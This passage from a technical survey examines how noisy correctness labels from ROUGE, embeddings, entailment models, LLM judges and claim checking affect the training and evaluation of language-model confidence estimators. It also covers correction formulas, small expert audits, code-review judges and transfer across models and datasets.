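F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Janiak and colleagues set the threshold for label 1 at an F1 of 0.3. Answer A shares no word with the reference and scores 0. Answer C contains the whole reference but has 13 words, so it scores 4 / (13 + 2) = 0.27. Answer B is the only wrong answer, but it is also the only one that passes, because it shares "episodes" with the reference and scores 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

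Using recall alone removes the penalty for length. With a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer, C passes and B fails. But "22, 23 or 24 episodes" would also pass.

Embedding similarity compares vectors, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. SentenceBERT computes one vector for each text and takes the cosine of the angle between them. BERTScore computes one for each token, pairs it with the closest token in the other text, and combines the similarities into precision, recall and F1. Answer A may now score well, because "twenty-four" and "24" mean the same. But "23" and "24" are closely related too, and B differs from the reference only in that number, so a wrong answer of the right type can score very high.

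An entailment model is a classifier trained to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. "The season had 23 episodes" contradicts the reference, so B gets 0. The reference follows from C, but C does not follow from the reference, which doesn't mention September 2017. A builder who requires the answer to follow from the reference will therefore reject C for its extra detail. If the builder instead requires only that the reference follow from the answer, C will be accepted, but so will a version of C with a false date.

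A judge with a reference answer receives the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a verdict. Janiak and colleagues' judge could reply "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", and they counted refusals as wrong. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a finer scale of 0, 2 or 4 points for no, partial or exact agreement. The judge scores each answer twice, with the texts in different orders to offset any preference for one position, and the final score is the average divided by four. A judge should accept A and C and reject B. It can still be too lenient with a near miss, and any mistake in the reference carries over into its verdict. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran warn that a judge tends to accept all of a long list when most of its entries look plausible, so they pair each entry with its closest reference entry and have the judge mark every pair separately.

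Claim checking extends this to longer texts. A model splits the answer into claims, looks for each one in retrieved sources, and combines the verdicts. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers that human annotators checked in a similar way, sentence by sentence. An answer counted as wrong if it had even one sentence that the source contradicted or did not mention. Under this rule, C counts as wrong if the retrieved page gives the number of episodes but not the starting date.

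The strict rule also rejects correct answers more often when they are long. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, a correct answer with one claim passes 95% of the time, but one with ten claims passes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Wrong answers pass when the retrieved source contains the same mistake.

| Proxy | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
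| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Embedding similarity | depends on threshold | probably 1 | depends on threshold |
| Entailment | 1 | 0 | depends on direction |
| Judge with reference | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claim checking | 1 | 0 | depends on the source found |

The first three rows are exact calculations. The rest are the results expected if the underlying model makes no mistakes, which is a generous assumption.

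### How often the cheap proxies disagree with people

To test ROUGE on real answers, Janiak and colleagues took 200 answers by Mistral-7B, a small open model, to questions that people had typed into Google. Three annotators marked each answer. ROUGE labelled 95.7% of the wrong answers as wrong (its recall), but only 40.1% of the answers it labelled wrong were actually wrong (its precision). The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had the same recall and a precision of 73.6%.

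These figures and the published agreement scores imply that 70 of the answers were wrong and 130 were correct. ROUGE rejected 67 of the wrong answers and 100 of the correct ones, so its *f* was 0.04 and its *t* only 0.23. The judge also rejected 67 wrong answers but only 24 correct ones, so its *t* was 0.82.

The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the sample could make ROUGE look worse than it usually is, but their larger results suggest that any distortion is small. On the full set of 3,610 questions, with no example answers in the prompt, ROUGE labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct and the judge 39.0%. ROUGE therefore accepted at most a fifth of the answers the judge approved. An estimator perfectly calibrated to those ROUGE labels would have an average confidence of about 8%.

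Most of these errors come from length, as with answer C. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the threshold, whether or not they were correct. Adding five short example answers to the prompt helps because the model then imitates the format of the references. With these examples, the two shares labelled correct still differed for Mistral (20.9% and 35.8%) but were almost equal for the similar-sized Llama 3.1 (28.1% and 29.2%).

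*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared more proxies with human judgments. Four annotators marked each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Each range covers the four annotators.

| Proxy | Threshold | Kappa with annotators |
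|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Judge with reference (Qwen2.5-72B) | none | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another annotator | none | 0.83–0.86 |

A kappa of 0 here usually means that the threshold gave nearly every answer the same label. No single threshold fixes this, because the better threshold depends on the dataset. On the trivia questions, ROUGE-L F1 had a kappa of 0.41–0.47 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.07–0.09 at 0.3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its kappa was 0.10–0.13 at the lower threshold and 0.38–0.48 at the higher one.

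AlignScore, a small model trained on entailment and several related tasks, matched a judge many times its size, but that result may not carry over to other data. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a different entailment classifier, trained on dialogue, using F1 averaged over both classes, where guessing gives 0.50 to 0.56. The classifier scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on three dialogue datasets from one benchmark. It did no better than guessing on two datasets from another benchmark, scoring 0.49 and 0.53, although one of the two was also dialogue. A GPT-4 judge scored between 0.66 and 0.84 on all five datasets.

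### When the label and the score share a bias

Wrong labels also distort comparisons between estimators. Janiak and colleagues scored Mistral's answers with several hallucination detectors, which are confidence estimators for factual text, and computed each detector's AUROC with ROUGE labels and again with the judge's labels. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were under the model. Semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled answers vary in meaning, and Eigenscore measures how much the samples differ in the model's internal activations. The last detector uses only the length of the answer.

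| Score (Mistral, Google questions) | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beats all three detectors, and semantic entropy comes last. With judge labels, semantic entropy comes first.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity. It is calculated by dividing the difference between 0.852 and 0.584 by the lower number. Measured from the starting value of 0.852, the drop is 31%. For Llama, however, the average AUROC of perplexity over three datasets rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725.

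Answer length still helps somewhat to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when a judge supplies the labels. When the prompt contained examples, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, above Eigenscore (0.694) and perplexity (0.635) but below semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, length reached 0.721 and perplexity 0.784. An elaborate detector should therefore have to outperform length before anyone adopts it. Part of the relation between length and accuracy seems to be causal, because accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.4% when the prompt asked for detailed answers instead of brief ones. However, the detailed answers were about equally long, so length no longer separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

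Another experiment shows that the ROUGE-based numbers depend little on facts. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times without changing their content, AUROC on the Google questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Santilli and colleagues prove when this kind of distortion occurs. Let α be the share of answers labelled 1 that are truly correct, and β the share of answers labelled 0 that are truly wrong. Assume first that, among correct answers and among wrong ones, the label's errors are unrelated to the score under test. To compute AUROC, draw one answer labelled 1 and one labelled 0:

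- With probability αβ, both labels are right, and the score orders the pair as the labels do with probability AUROC.
- With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), both labels are wrong, so this probability becomes 1 − AUROC.
- Otherwise, both answers are correct or both are wrong, and the probability is one half.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (α + β − 1)(AUROC − 0.5).

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, the factor α + β − 1 is 0.7. A true AUROC of 0.80 is then measured as 0.71, and one of 0.70 as 0.64. Every score shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same as long as α + β is greater than 1.

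If the errors are related to the score, no common factor exists and the ranking can change. For example, a proxy might accept four short answers and reject four long ones when two of each are correct. A score based only on brevity then has a true AUROC of 0.5 but a measured AUROC of 1. An ideal estimator that gives 90% to every correct answer and 10% to every wrong one has a true AUROC of 1 but a measured AUROC of 0.5.

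Real proxies are less extreme, but the effect is large enough to change published rankings. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four datasets and four models with seven correctness functions. They changed nothing else, and the ranking of the methods depended on the function. Plain answer length did well when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when they came from a judge or AlignScore.

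Training on such labels passes the bias on to the estimator. The researchers trained one of the methods, a logistic regression probe on the model's internal activations, once on ROUGE-L labels and once on judge labels. The rank correlation between the probe's confidence and answer length was −0.7 with ROUGE-L labels and 0 with judge labels.

Length is the easiest shared bias to find, but there may be others. Unusual vocabulary, for instance, could make a model less certain and also reduce its answer's overlap with the reference.

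### How far to trust a judge

When judges are given a reference answer and the response is short, they agree with people on more than 90% of answers. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a judge built on Qwen3-32B matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) reports 95.8% agreement between judge and annotators, compared with 93.7% between annotators. But the annotators saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the 95.8% figure.

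Judges sometimes agree with annotators only somewhat more than word-overlap metrics do. In the comparison by Santilli and colleagues, kappa with the annotators was 0.80–0.85 for the judge and 0.71–0.75 for ROUGE-L recall.

Agreement falls when the judge has no reference answer and must check a response against a long document. On TRIVIA+, where source texts reach 94,000 characters, the judge's labels were 74.9% accurate.

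The direction of the errors also varies. Janiak and colleagues' judge mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (2026) tested a judge with access to the source documents on 50 questions about French parliamentary history. The judge approved all 20 answers that an expert considered correct, but agreed with the expert much less often about the wrong ones. Builders therefore cannot reuse *t* and *f* from another project. They have to estimate them by auditing their own data, sampling accepted and rejected answers separately, as for a test suite.

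Maths and code allow a stricter comparison, because a program can check the same outputs that the judge rates. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had Claude Sonnet 5 rate responses from 1 to 7, showing it only the prompt and the response. For 27 maths problems, a program compared the final number with a computed answer, and for 13 programming tasks it ran hidden tests. Qwen2.5-7B's responses had a mean rating of 6.07 if they passed the check and 2.45 if they failed. For Llama 3.1, the means were 5.84 and 2.04. No response that failed was rated 6 or above.

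Labelling ratings of 6 or 7 as 1 would thus have given an *f* of zero on these tasks. Kaplan does not report how many correct responses scored below 6, so *t* is unknown. The wrong responses may also have been unusually easy to spot, because some of the methods Kaplan was studying to make models cheaper to run badly damaged the output. By the published counts, 170 of Qwen's 320 responses failed the check, and 96 of those came from the three most damaging settings. With only 40 tasks, an occasional false pass could easily have gone unseen.

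Other comparisons on code are less favourable. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) paired a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 short tasks and asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether each program met its requirement. The models often rejected correct programs, and asking for an explanation and a corrected version raised the error rate. A prompt that asks for faults seems to encourage a model to find some, so a plain yes-or-no question may give better labels.

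*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares using models to judge programs with using them to write tests. Models with 3 to 72 billion parameters judged whether programs were correct with an F1 of 0.74–0.90, measured against execution results. Test suites written by the same models caught 94–99.8% of wrong programs but accepted only 19–42% of correct ones. Most of these false rejections came from suites that rejected even the reference solution. Suites that accepted it had a false-fail rate of at most 5%. If a builder has one known correct program per task, model-written tests screened against it may be a better source of labels than a judge.

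### Testing and training on noisy labels

TRIVIA+ has both careful human labels and several sets of noisy labels, so researchers can measure the effect of label errors directly. For the careful labels, each sentence received up to six votes, because a single annotator was right about 77% of the time and two who agreed were right 89% of the time.

Chen and colleagues first tested detectors on noisy labels. One detector was a judge with three difficult examples added to its prompt. Its F1 at finding unsupported answers was 0.692 against the human labels and 0.929 against noisy labels from the same judge without the examples. The two versions make many of the same mistakes, which are scored as correct under the noisy labels. Even the score of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a different model, rose from 0.663 to 0.708. Randomly flipping 15% of the human labels instead lowered the first detector's score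 to 0.613.

The same judge should not supply both an answer's correctness label and a feature used to estimate confidence in that answer. Santilli and colleagues similarly warn about using one model both as the correctness function and as part of the uncertainty method.

Noise in the training labels did less harm. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.663 on clean test data when trained on human labels, 0.643 when trained on the judge's labels, and between 0.631 and 0.638 when trained with three kinds of simulated annotator error. Random flips gave the lowest F1 (0.631) but also the highest accuracy (0.732), so these results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that errors which depend on the answer hurt detection more than random ones.

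F1 and accuracy depend only on which side of a threshold each answer's probability falls, so they would not show whether the noisy labels had shifted the probabilities. A confidence estimator could therefore lose little F1 and still become miscalibrated.

### Choosing a proxy

| Proxy | Cost | Typical error | Direction of bias | When to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Almost nothing | Rejects another wording | Against correct answers | Multiple choice, fixed formats |
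| ROUGE-L F1 | Almost nothing | Rejects long answers, accepts a wrong number | Against long answers | Short answers in the reference's format, with a threshold tuned on human labels |
| ROUGE-L recall | Almost nothing | Accepts several guesses at once | Towards answers that list options | Quick check when a judge costs too much |
| Embedding similarity | One pass of a small model | Accepts a wrong answer of the right type | Depends on the threshold, often against long answers | Rarely for labels |
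| Entailment model | One pass of a small model | Fails on unfamiliar data, mishandles extra detail | Depends on the direction of the test | Large datasets, after a check against human labels |
| Judge with reference | One or two calls to a large model | Accepts near misses, repeats errors in the reference | Varies with model and prompt, little length bias | Default for short factual answers |
| Judge without reference | One call to a large model | Misses errors in long documents, finds faults in correct code | Varies with task and prompt | When no reference exists, with a human audit |
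| Claim checking | Retrieval and several model calls per answer | Rejects true claims missing from the source | Against long answers under the strict rule | Long answers with many facts |

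## Choosing between many weak labels and few exact ones

Suppose a builder can afford either 10,000 labels from a judge or 100 from experts who check each output thoroughly. The judge makes more mistakes, so which set is better depends on what an estimator learns from wrong labels.

### What an estimator learns from imperfect labels

Take all the outputs that look the same to an estimator because they have the same features, and let *p* be the share of them that are correct. A share *t* of the correct outputs gets label 1, and so does a share *f* of the wrong ones. The total share with label 1 is therefore

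*q* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*.

An estimator that fits its labels perfectly returns *q*, but its user wants *p*. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version of this formula in which *t* and *f* can differ between outputs. For now, we assume they are the same for every output. The test suite in the earlier worked example had *t* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.15, so *q* = 0.15 + 0.83*p*.

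| True chance *p* | Learned confidence *q* | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.897 | −0.003 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | +0.048 |
| 0.20 | 0.316 | +0.116 |

False passes and false fails almost cancel out at the top of the table. Further down, more of the outputs are wrong, so there are more false passes. This makes the estimator overconfident about the outputs that a user most needs to reject, and it never returns a confidence below 0.15. Testing it on labels from the same suite will not expose the problem. If the three groups are equally large, its ECE is 0 on those labels and 0.056 on the true labels.

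Ranking the outputs by *q* gives the same order as ranking them by *p*, because *q* rises with *p* whenever *t* is greater than *f*. An accept-or-reject gate can therefore still work, but it needs a different threshold. An output with *p* = 0.5 gets a *q* of 0.565, so a gate that accepts everything with *q* above 0.5 lets through outputs whose true chance is as low as 0.42.

A builder who knows *t* and *f* can undo the distortion with

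*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

the formula that corrected the average pass rate earlier. It works equally well on single predictions: (0.648 − 0.15) / 0.83 = 0.60.

Wrong labels in the test data also move the measured AUROC towards 0.5, as Santilli and colleagues' formula showed. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves the same result in terms of *a*, the share of passing outputs that are wrong, and *b*, the share of failing outputs that are correct. The measured AUROC's distance from 0.5 is the true distance multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. Both shares depend on how many of a model's outputs are correct, so one test suite can reduce AUROC by different amounts for different models. The table applies the suite above to the three models from the earlier example, with an estimator whose true AUROC is 0.80 for each.

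| Correct programs | *a* | *b* | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the estimator ranks the middle model's programs best.

Experiments confirm that training on noisy labels does little harm to ranking when the errors are random. Menon and colleagues (2015) flipped training labels at random and tested the resulting classifiers on clean data. With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4, AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.951 on a spam dataset and from 0.991 to 0.988 on handwritten digits.

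The same paper gives a way to estimate *t* and *f* without any exact labels. If some outputs are certainly correct and others certainly wrong, the highest value of *q* equals *t* and the lowest equals *f*. Confidence estimators seldom have features good enough to identify such outputs. Suppose that *p* only ranges from 0.20 to 0.90, so that *q* ranges from 0.316 to 0.897. A builder who takes these two values of *q* for *f* and *t* will wrongly change 0.20 to 0 and 0.90 to 1. A plain logistic regression can also give wrong estimates of *t* and *f*, because it can return values near 0 and 1 however noisy its labels are.

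### When the errors depend on the output

So far we have assumed that the proxy treats all correct outputs alike and all wrong outputs alike. Word-overlap labels break this assumption because they reject correct long answers more often than correct short ones. In the following example, half the answers are short and half are long, and a proxy accepts 95% of the correct short answers but only half of the correct long ones.

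| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| *t* | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| *f* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Labelled correct (*q*) | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Corrected with the overall *t* of 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The long answers are better, but the estimator learns to give the short ones higher confidence. The correction makes this harder to notice because it brings the average to the correct value, 0.70, while both groups are off by 24 points and still in the wrong order. Correcting each group with its own *t* would give the true values, but the builder has to know to split the answers by length.

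Topic can cause the same problem. If the hidden tests for a task require a function name that isn't in the description, almost no patch passes, right or wrong. Both *t* and *f* are then close to 0 for that task, and so is *q*, whatever *p* is. No formula can recover *p* from such labels, so the estimator learns only that tasks of this kind fail.

Errors that depend on difficulty can be less harmful. In the 2016 paper, Menon and colleagues show that the order is preserved if the error rates depend only on *p* and are highest for outputs near *p* = 0.5. The false-fail rate must also not grow relative to the false-pass rate as *p* rises. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotators, who make most of their mistakes on hard cases.

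They also study errors whose rate varies freely between outputs but is the same for right and wrong ones. A threshold of 0.5 is then safe, because *q* is above 0.5 exactly when *p* is. Any other threshold shifts by an amount that depends on the error rate. For an output with *p* = 0.9, *q* is 0.86 if the proxy errs 5% of the time on that topic and 0.66 if it errs 30% of the time. A gate meant to accept outputs at least 90% likely to be correct would need a different threshold for each topic.

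When label errors can depend on the output in any way, noisy labels alone don't determine the individual probabilities. Recovering them requires additional structure, as *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) notes about its own method. In practice, this means getting exact labels for at least some outputs of each kind.

### How many exact labels is a proxy worth?

If half the outputs in a group of similar outputs are correct, estimating that share from 100 exact labels gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. A proxy that gives label 1 to 90% of correct outputs (*t* = 0.9) and 20% of incorrect ones (*f* = 0.2) will give it to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 55% of the group. With 10,000 proxy labels, the standard error is about 0.005, but the estimate will be close to 0.55, which is 0.05 too high, and adding more proxy labels will not correct this error.

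At *p* = 0.9, the proxy gives label 1 to 83% of the outputs, a bias of −0.07. An estimate of *p* from 100 exact labels has a standard error of 0.03. The last column below shows the number of exact labels at which the standard error is as large as the proxy's bias. This number is *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the square of the bias.

| *p* | Share with proxy label 1 | Bias | Equivalent exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|
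| 0.1 | 0.27 | +0.17 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | −0.07 | 18 |

An unlimited supply of this proxy's labels estimates *p*, the fraction of a group that is correct, about as well as 18 exact labels when *p* is 90%, and about as well as three when *p* is 10%. The proxy does well near *p* = 2/3, where its false positives and false negatives cancel out, but the builder can't count on this because *p* isn't known beforehand.

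However, an estimator has to cover many groups, which favours the proxy. If the labels are split evenly across 20 groups, 100 exact labels leave five per group, and the standard error at *p* = 0.5 grows to 0.22. The 10,000 proxy labels still provide 500 per group.

The number of labels an estimator needs also depends on how simple it is. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe on a language model's internal activations to predict from a trivia question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. The probe subtracts the average activation for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right, which gives a direction, and scores a new question by how far its activation lies along that direction. The probe worked robustly with 160 labelled questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from all 48,540. Its scores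 rank questions but are not probabilities, so converting them into confidence requires further labels.

### Paying for the correction with a small exact set

The builder can use both sets of labels by checking the proxy against the 100 exact labels instead of training on them. Suppose the experts find that 50 of the 100 outputs are correct and 50 are wrong. The builder can then estimate *t* and *f* by comparing the experts' labels with the proxy's, and use the formula above to correct all 20 groups.

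These estimates have errors of their own, which carry over into the corrected confidence. To a good approximation,

variance of *p* = [Var(*q*) + *p*² Var(*t*) + (1 − *p*)² Var(*f*)] / (*t* − *f*)².

Here Var(*q*) comes from the proxy labels in the group, while Var(*t*) and Var(*f*) come from the audit. An error in *t* matters most when most outputs are correct, and an error in *f* matters most when most are wrong. Dividing by *t* − *f* magnifies the errors in *q*, *t* and *f*. The next table compares the root-mean-square error, which includes bias, in one of the 20 groups.

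| *p* | 5 exact labels | 500 proxy labels | 500 proxy labels, corrected by the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The first and last methods both use 100 exact labels, but the audit uses them far better. The correction helps most where the proxy's bias is large. At *p* = 0.5 it does slightly more harm than good, because it replaces a bias of 0.05 with an uncertainty of 0.06.

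An error in the estimated *t* or *f* shifts the estimates for all 20 groups together, so collecting more proxy labels doesn't help much. Even with an unlimited number, the typical error at *p* = 0.5 would be 0.05. Halving that error would take an audit of 400.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to a model's overall accuracy, using a small audit set of outputs marked by both people and the judge. It criticizes the usual practice of reporting a judge's score without a confidence interval. An interval that covers only the sampling of test questions would be too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty from the audit set.

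The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. With *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4, the builder divides by 0.2, which multiplies every error by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this and about reusing one audit for several models. A judge may be more lenient with one model's style than with another's, and when two models are nearly tied, a small leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead. The same risk arises when the builder of a confidence estimator audits one model's outputs and then switches to a newer model.

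### Exact labels for faults that the inputs do not show

Even perfect labels are of limited use, because an estimator can only use them to interpret the features it has. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, measured how much this matters for code. It aimed to improve judges that review code changes written by AI agents. The method keeps the judge's model fixed and rewrites its prompt. In each round, the judge gives verdicts on a training set of code changes. A language model then reads the cases where verdict and label disagree and proposes edits to the prompt, pairing every new reason to fail a change with a reason to pass one. The method uses separate validation data to choose which version of the prompt to keep. The researchers call this calibration, though it fits verdicts to labels and involves no probabilities.

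The researchers first tried the method with execution labels. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 579 tasks from Meta's own code base, each with tests that a correct change should pass. Removing empty patches left 417, of which 353 passed. The researchers trained on 127, validated on 85 and tested on another 85, which included 13 failures. The judge saw the agent's patch and the developers' reference patch, but no tests.

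Scott's π measures agreement on the same scale as kappa. For a judge that scores five weighted criteria, the new prompt raised π from 0.36 to 0.60. The judge caught 64% of the failures, up from 50%, and wrongly flagged 5% of good patches, down from 11%. Adjusting the old judge's threshold raised π to only 0.42, even when the threshold was chosen using the test data itself. A second judge, which answers only pass or fail, improved less with the new prompt, from 0.46 to 0.54. It caught 73% of the failures, up from 38%, but its precision on failures dropped from 0.80 to 0.53.

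The test set has only 13 failures, so the first judge's higher catch rate amounts to catching about two more. The improvement over the old prompt with a threshold tuned on the training data is still unlikely to be luck, because its 95% interval excluded zero in each of three repetitions.

The researchers then removed the reference patch, which most judges in practice don't have. Without it, the best prompt reached a π of 0.35 on the validation data and caught 5 of the 13 failures there.

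To find out why, they used a second model, called the teacher. It gets the judge's input plus the label, and it must either explain the label from the patch or abstain. On the validation data, the teacher never abstained on a pass, but it could explain only one of the 13 failures. For each of the other 12, the reason it gave was that the patch looked correct and only the hidden tests showed the fault.

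Two teams of engineers did no better when they reviewed 56 patches without knowing the outcomes, spending about five minutes on each. Of the 25 failures on which the teacher had abstained, one team called 2 incorrect and the other called 3. Of the 11 failures that the teacher had explained, each team called only 1 incorrect. Of the 20 good patches, the teams called only 12 and 9 correct. The teacher may have done better on the 11 failures because it had the answer, which makes a fault easier to find, although 4 of the 5 explanations that the researchers could check mechanically were right.

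Training on exact labels therefore cannot make an estimator recognize a fault that leaves no trace in its inputs, but it can make the estimator's confidence reflect how common such faults are. About 85% of the validation patches passed, so if good and bad patches look alike, the right confidence for each is 85%. Only labels that include the invisible failures can supply that number.

For this reason, a teacher that discards unexplained labels is risky for confidence estimation. Had Shahidi and colleagues removed the 12 unexplained failures, 72 of the remaining 73 patches would have been passes. An estimator trained on them would learn to assign 99% confidence to patches that pass 85% of the time. Their judge gives verdicts, so this problem affects it less. Anyone building an estimator should keep these cases and look for further inputs, such as the result of running the patch.

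Failures can sometimes be predicted even when they can't be explained. The judge caught 5 of the 13 failures, so at least 4 of those were ones the teacher couldn't explain. Perhaps the judge detected signs that often accompany failure but don't prove it, such as an unusually complicated patch. Some of the five may also be luck, because the researchers had chosen the prompt using the same data.

### Merged and abandoned changes

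Most changes that coding agents write have no test to check them, according to Shahidi and colleagues. These include clean-ups, performance improvements, and refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does. Development teams still label each change by merging or abandoning it.

If reviewers never merged a wrong change, *f* would be 0 and the formula would reduce to *q* = *tp*. The maintainers in the March 2026 study accepted 68% of good human patches. At that rate, a change with a 90% chance of being correct would have a 61% chance of being merged. Ranking changes by either probability would give the same order, and one audit of correct changes would be enough to estimate *t* and correct for it.

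Real merge decisions are less clear-cut. Shahidi and colleagues applied their teacher to 512 changes by an agent that makes Meta's code run faster. The teacher abstained on 5.5% of the merged changes, 32% of those abandoned as drafts, and 60% of those abandoned after a reviewer had seen them. The reviewers' comments suggest that these abstentions were often justified. Among the abandoned changes whose comments gave a reason, the reason was a visible problem in the code for 13 of the 19 whose label the teacher kept, but for only 14 of the 38 on which it abstained. The rest were duplicates, changes that later work had replaced, and changes that an automated clean-up had closed.

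The probability of abandoning a correct change depends on factors such as duplicated work, which may be unrelated to the features or strongly correlated with them. If one kind of optimization attracts many duplicate attempts, an estimator will learn to score that kind of code low.

To measure how well the teacher filters out wrong labels, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels on 185 of the changes. The teacher removed 13 of the 24 merged changes that had been relabeled "abandoned", along with 16 of the 73 that really had been abandoned. It was much worse at catching the opposite error, keeping 19 of the 22 abandoned changes that had been relabeled "merged". Overall, filtering lowered the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%. The teacher reduces false fails but leaves most false passes in place, because it misses bad changes that look good.

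On the execution-labelled patches, where failures are invisible, the same test gave a misleadingly good result. The share of wrong labels fell from 25.2% to 14.0%, but the teacher removed 20 of the 27 genuine failures as well as 19 of the 21 false ones, so deleting every failure would have worked as well.

The researchers then used the filtered labels to update the judge that screens this agent's changes. On 17 recent changes held out from training, π rose from 0.16 to 0.51, though the 95% interval for the gain is wide, from 0.00 to 0.74. The new judge approved all 8 merged changes, up from 6, but caught only 5 of the 9 abandoned ones, up from 4. This compares an old prompt with a new one, so it doesn't show how much the teacher contributed.

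On 16 older changes, π fell from 0.50 to −0.02. Most of these changes came from three workflows that the agent now seldom uses. The old judge had been tuned on such changes and the new one had not, so each did well on the kind of work it was tuned on. Both samples are tiny, but the results suggest that merge labels go out of date as the agent changes, and that a builder who keeps adding new labels to old ones should test only on recent outputs.

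### Transfer to other models and domains

If exact labels are scarce in one domain, an estimator could learn from another domain where they are plentiful. Anthropic tested an early version of this idea in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by training models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they could answer a question correctly. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of tasks, but were less well calibrated on them.

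More recent work shows the same split between ranking and calibration. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to estimate, from a question and another model's response, the probability that the response is correct. They trained it on eight models' responses to MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, with correctness labels from a judge that had the right answers.

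This estimator transferred well to models that were not in its training data. On the answers of Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876 and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.853 and 0.026 for an estimator trained on that model alone. On the answers of the larger Qwen3-32B, it did about as well as an estimator trained on that model alone. Llama3-70B was also no better than Qwen2.5-72B at predicting from the question alone whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2% respectively. Builders can therefore pool labels from several models, as long as the labels for each have similar errors.

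Moving to another dataset was harder. The table shows the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Estimator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| Trained on MMLU, then rescaled on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The ranking transferred without loss, but the calibration error more than quadrupled. Rescaling corrected most of that error. The 5% comes to about 700 labelled answers, compared with roughly 10,000 for training from scratch. If ranking transfers this well in general, a few exact labels from a new domain are best used to rescale an existing estimator.

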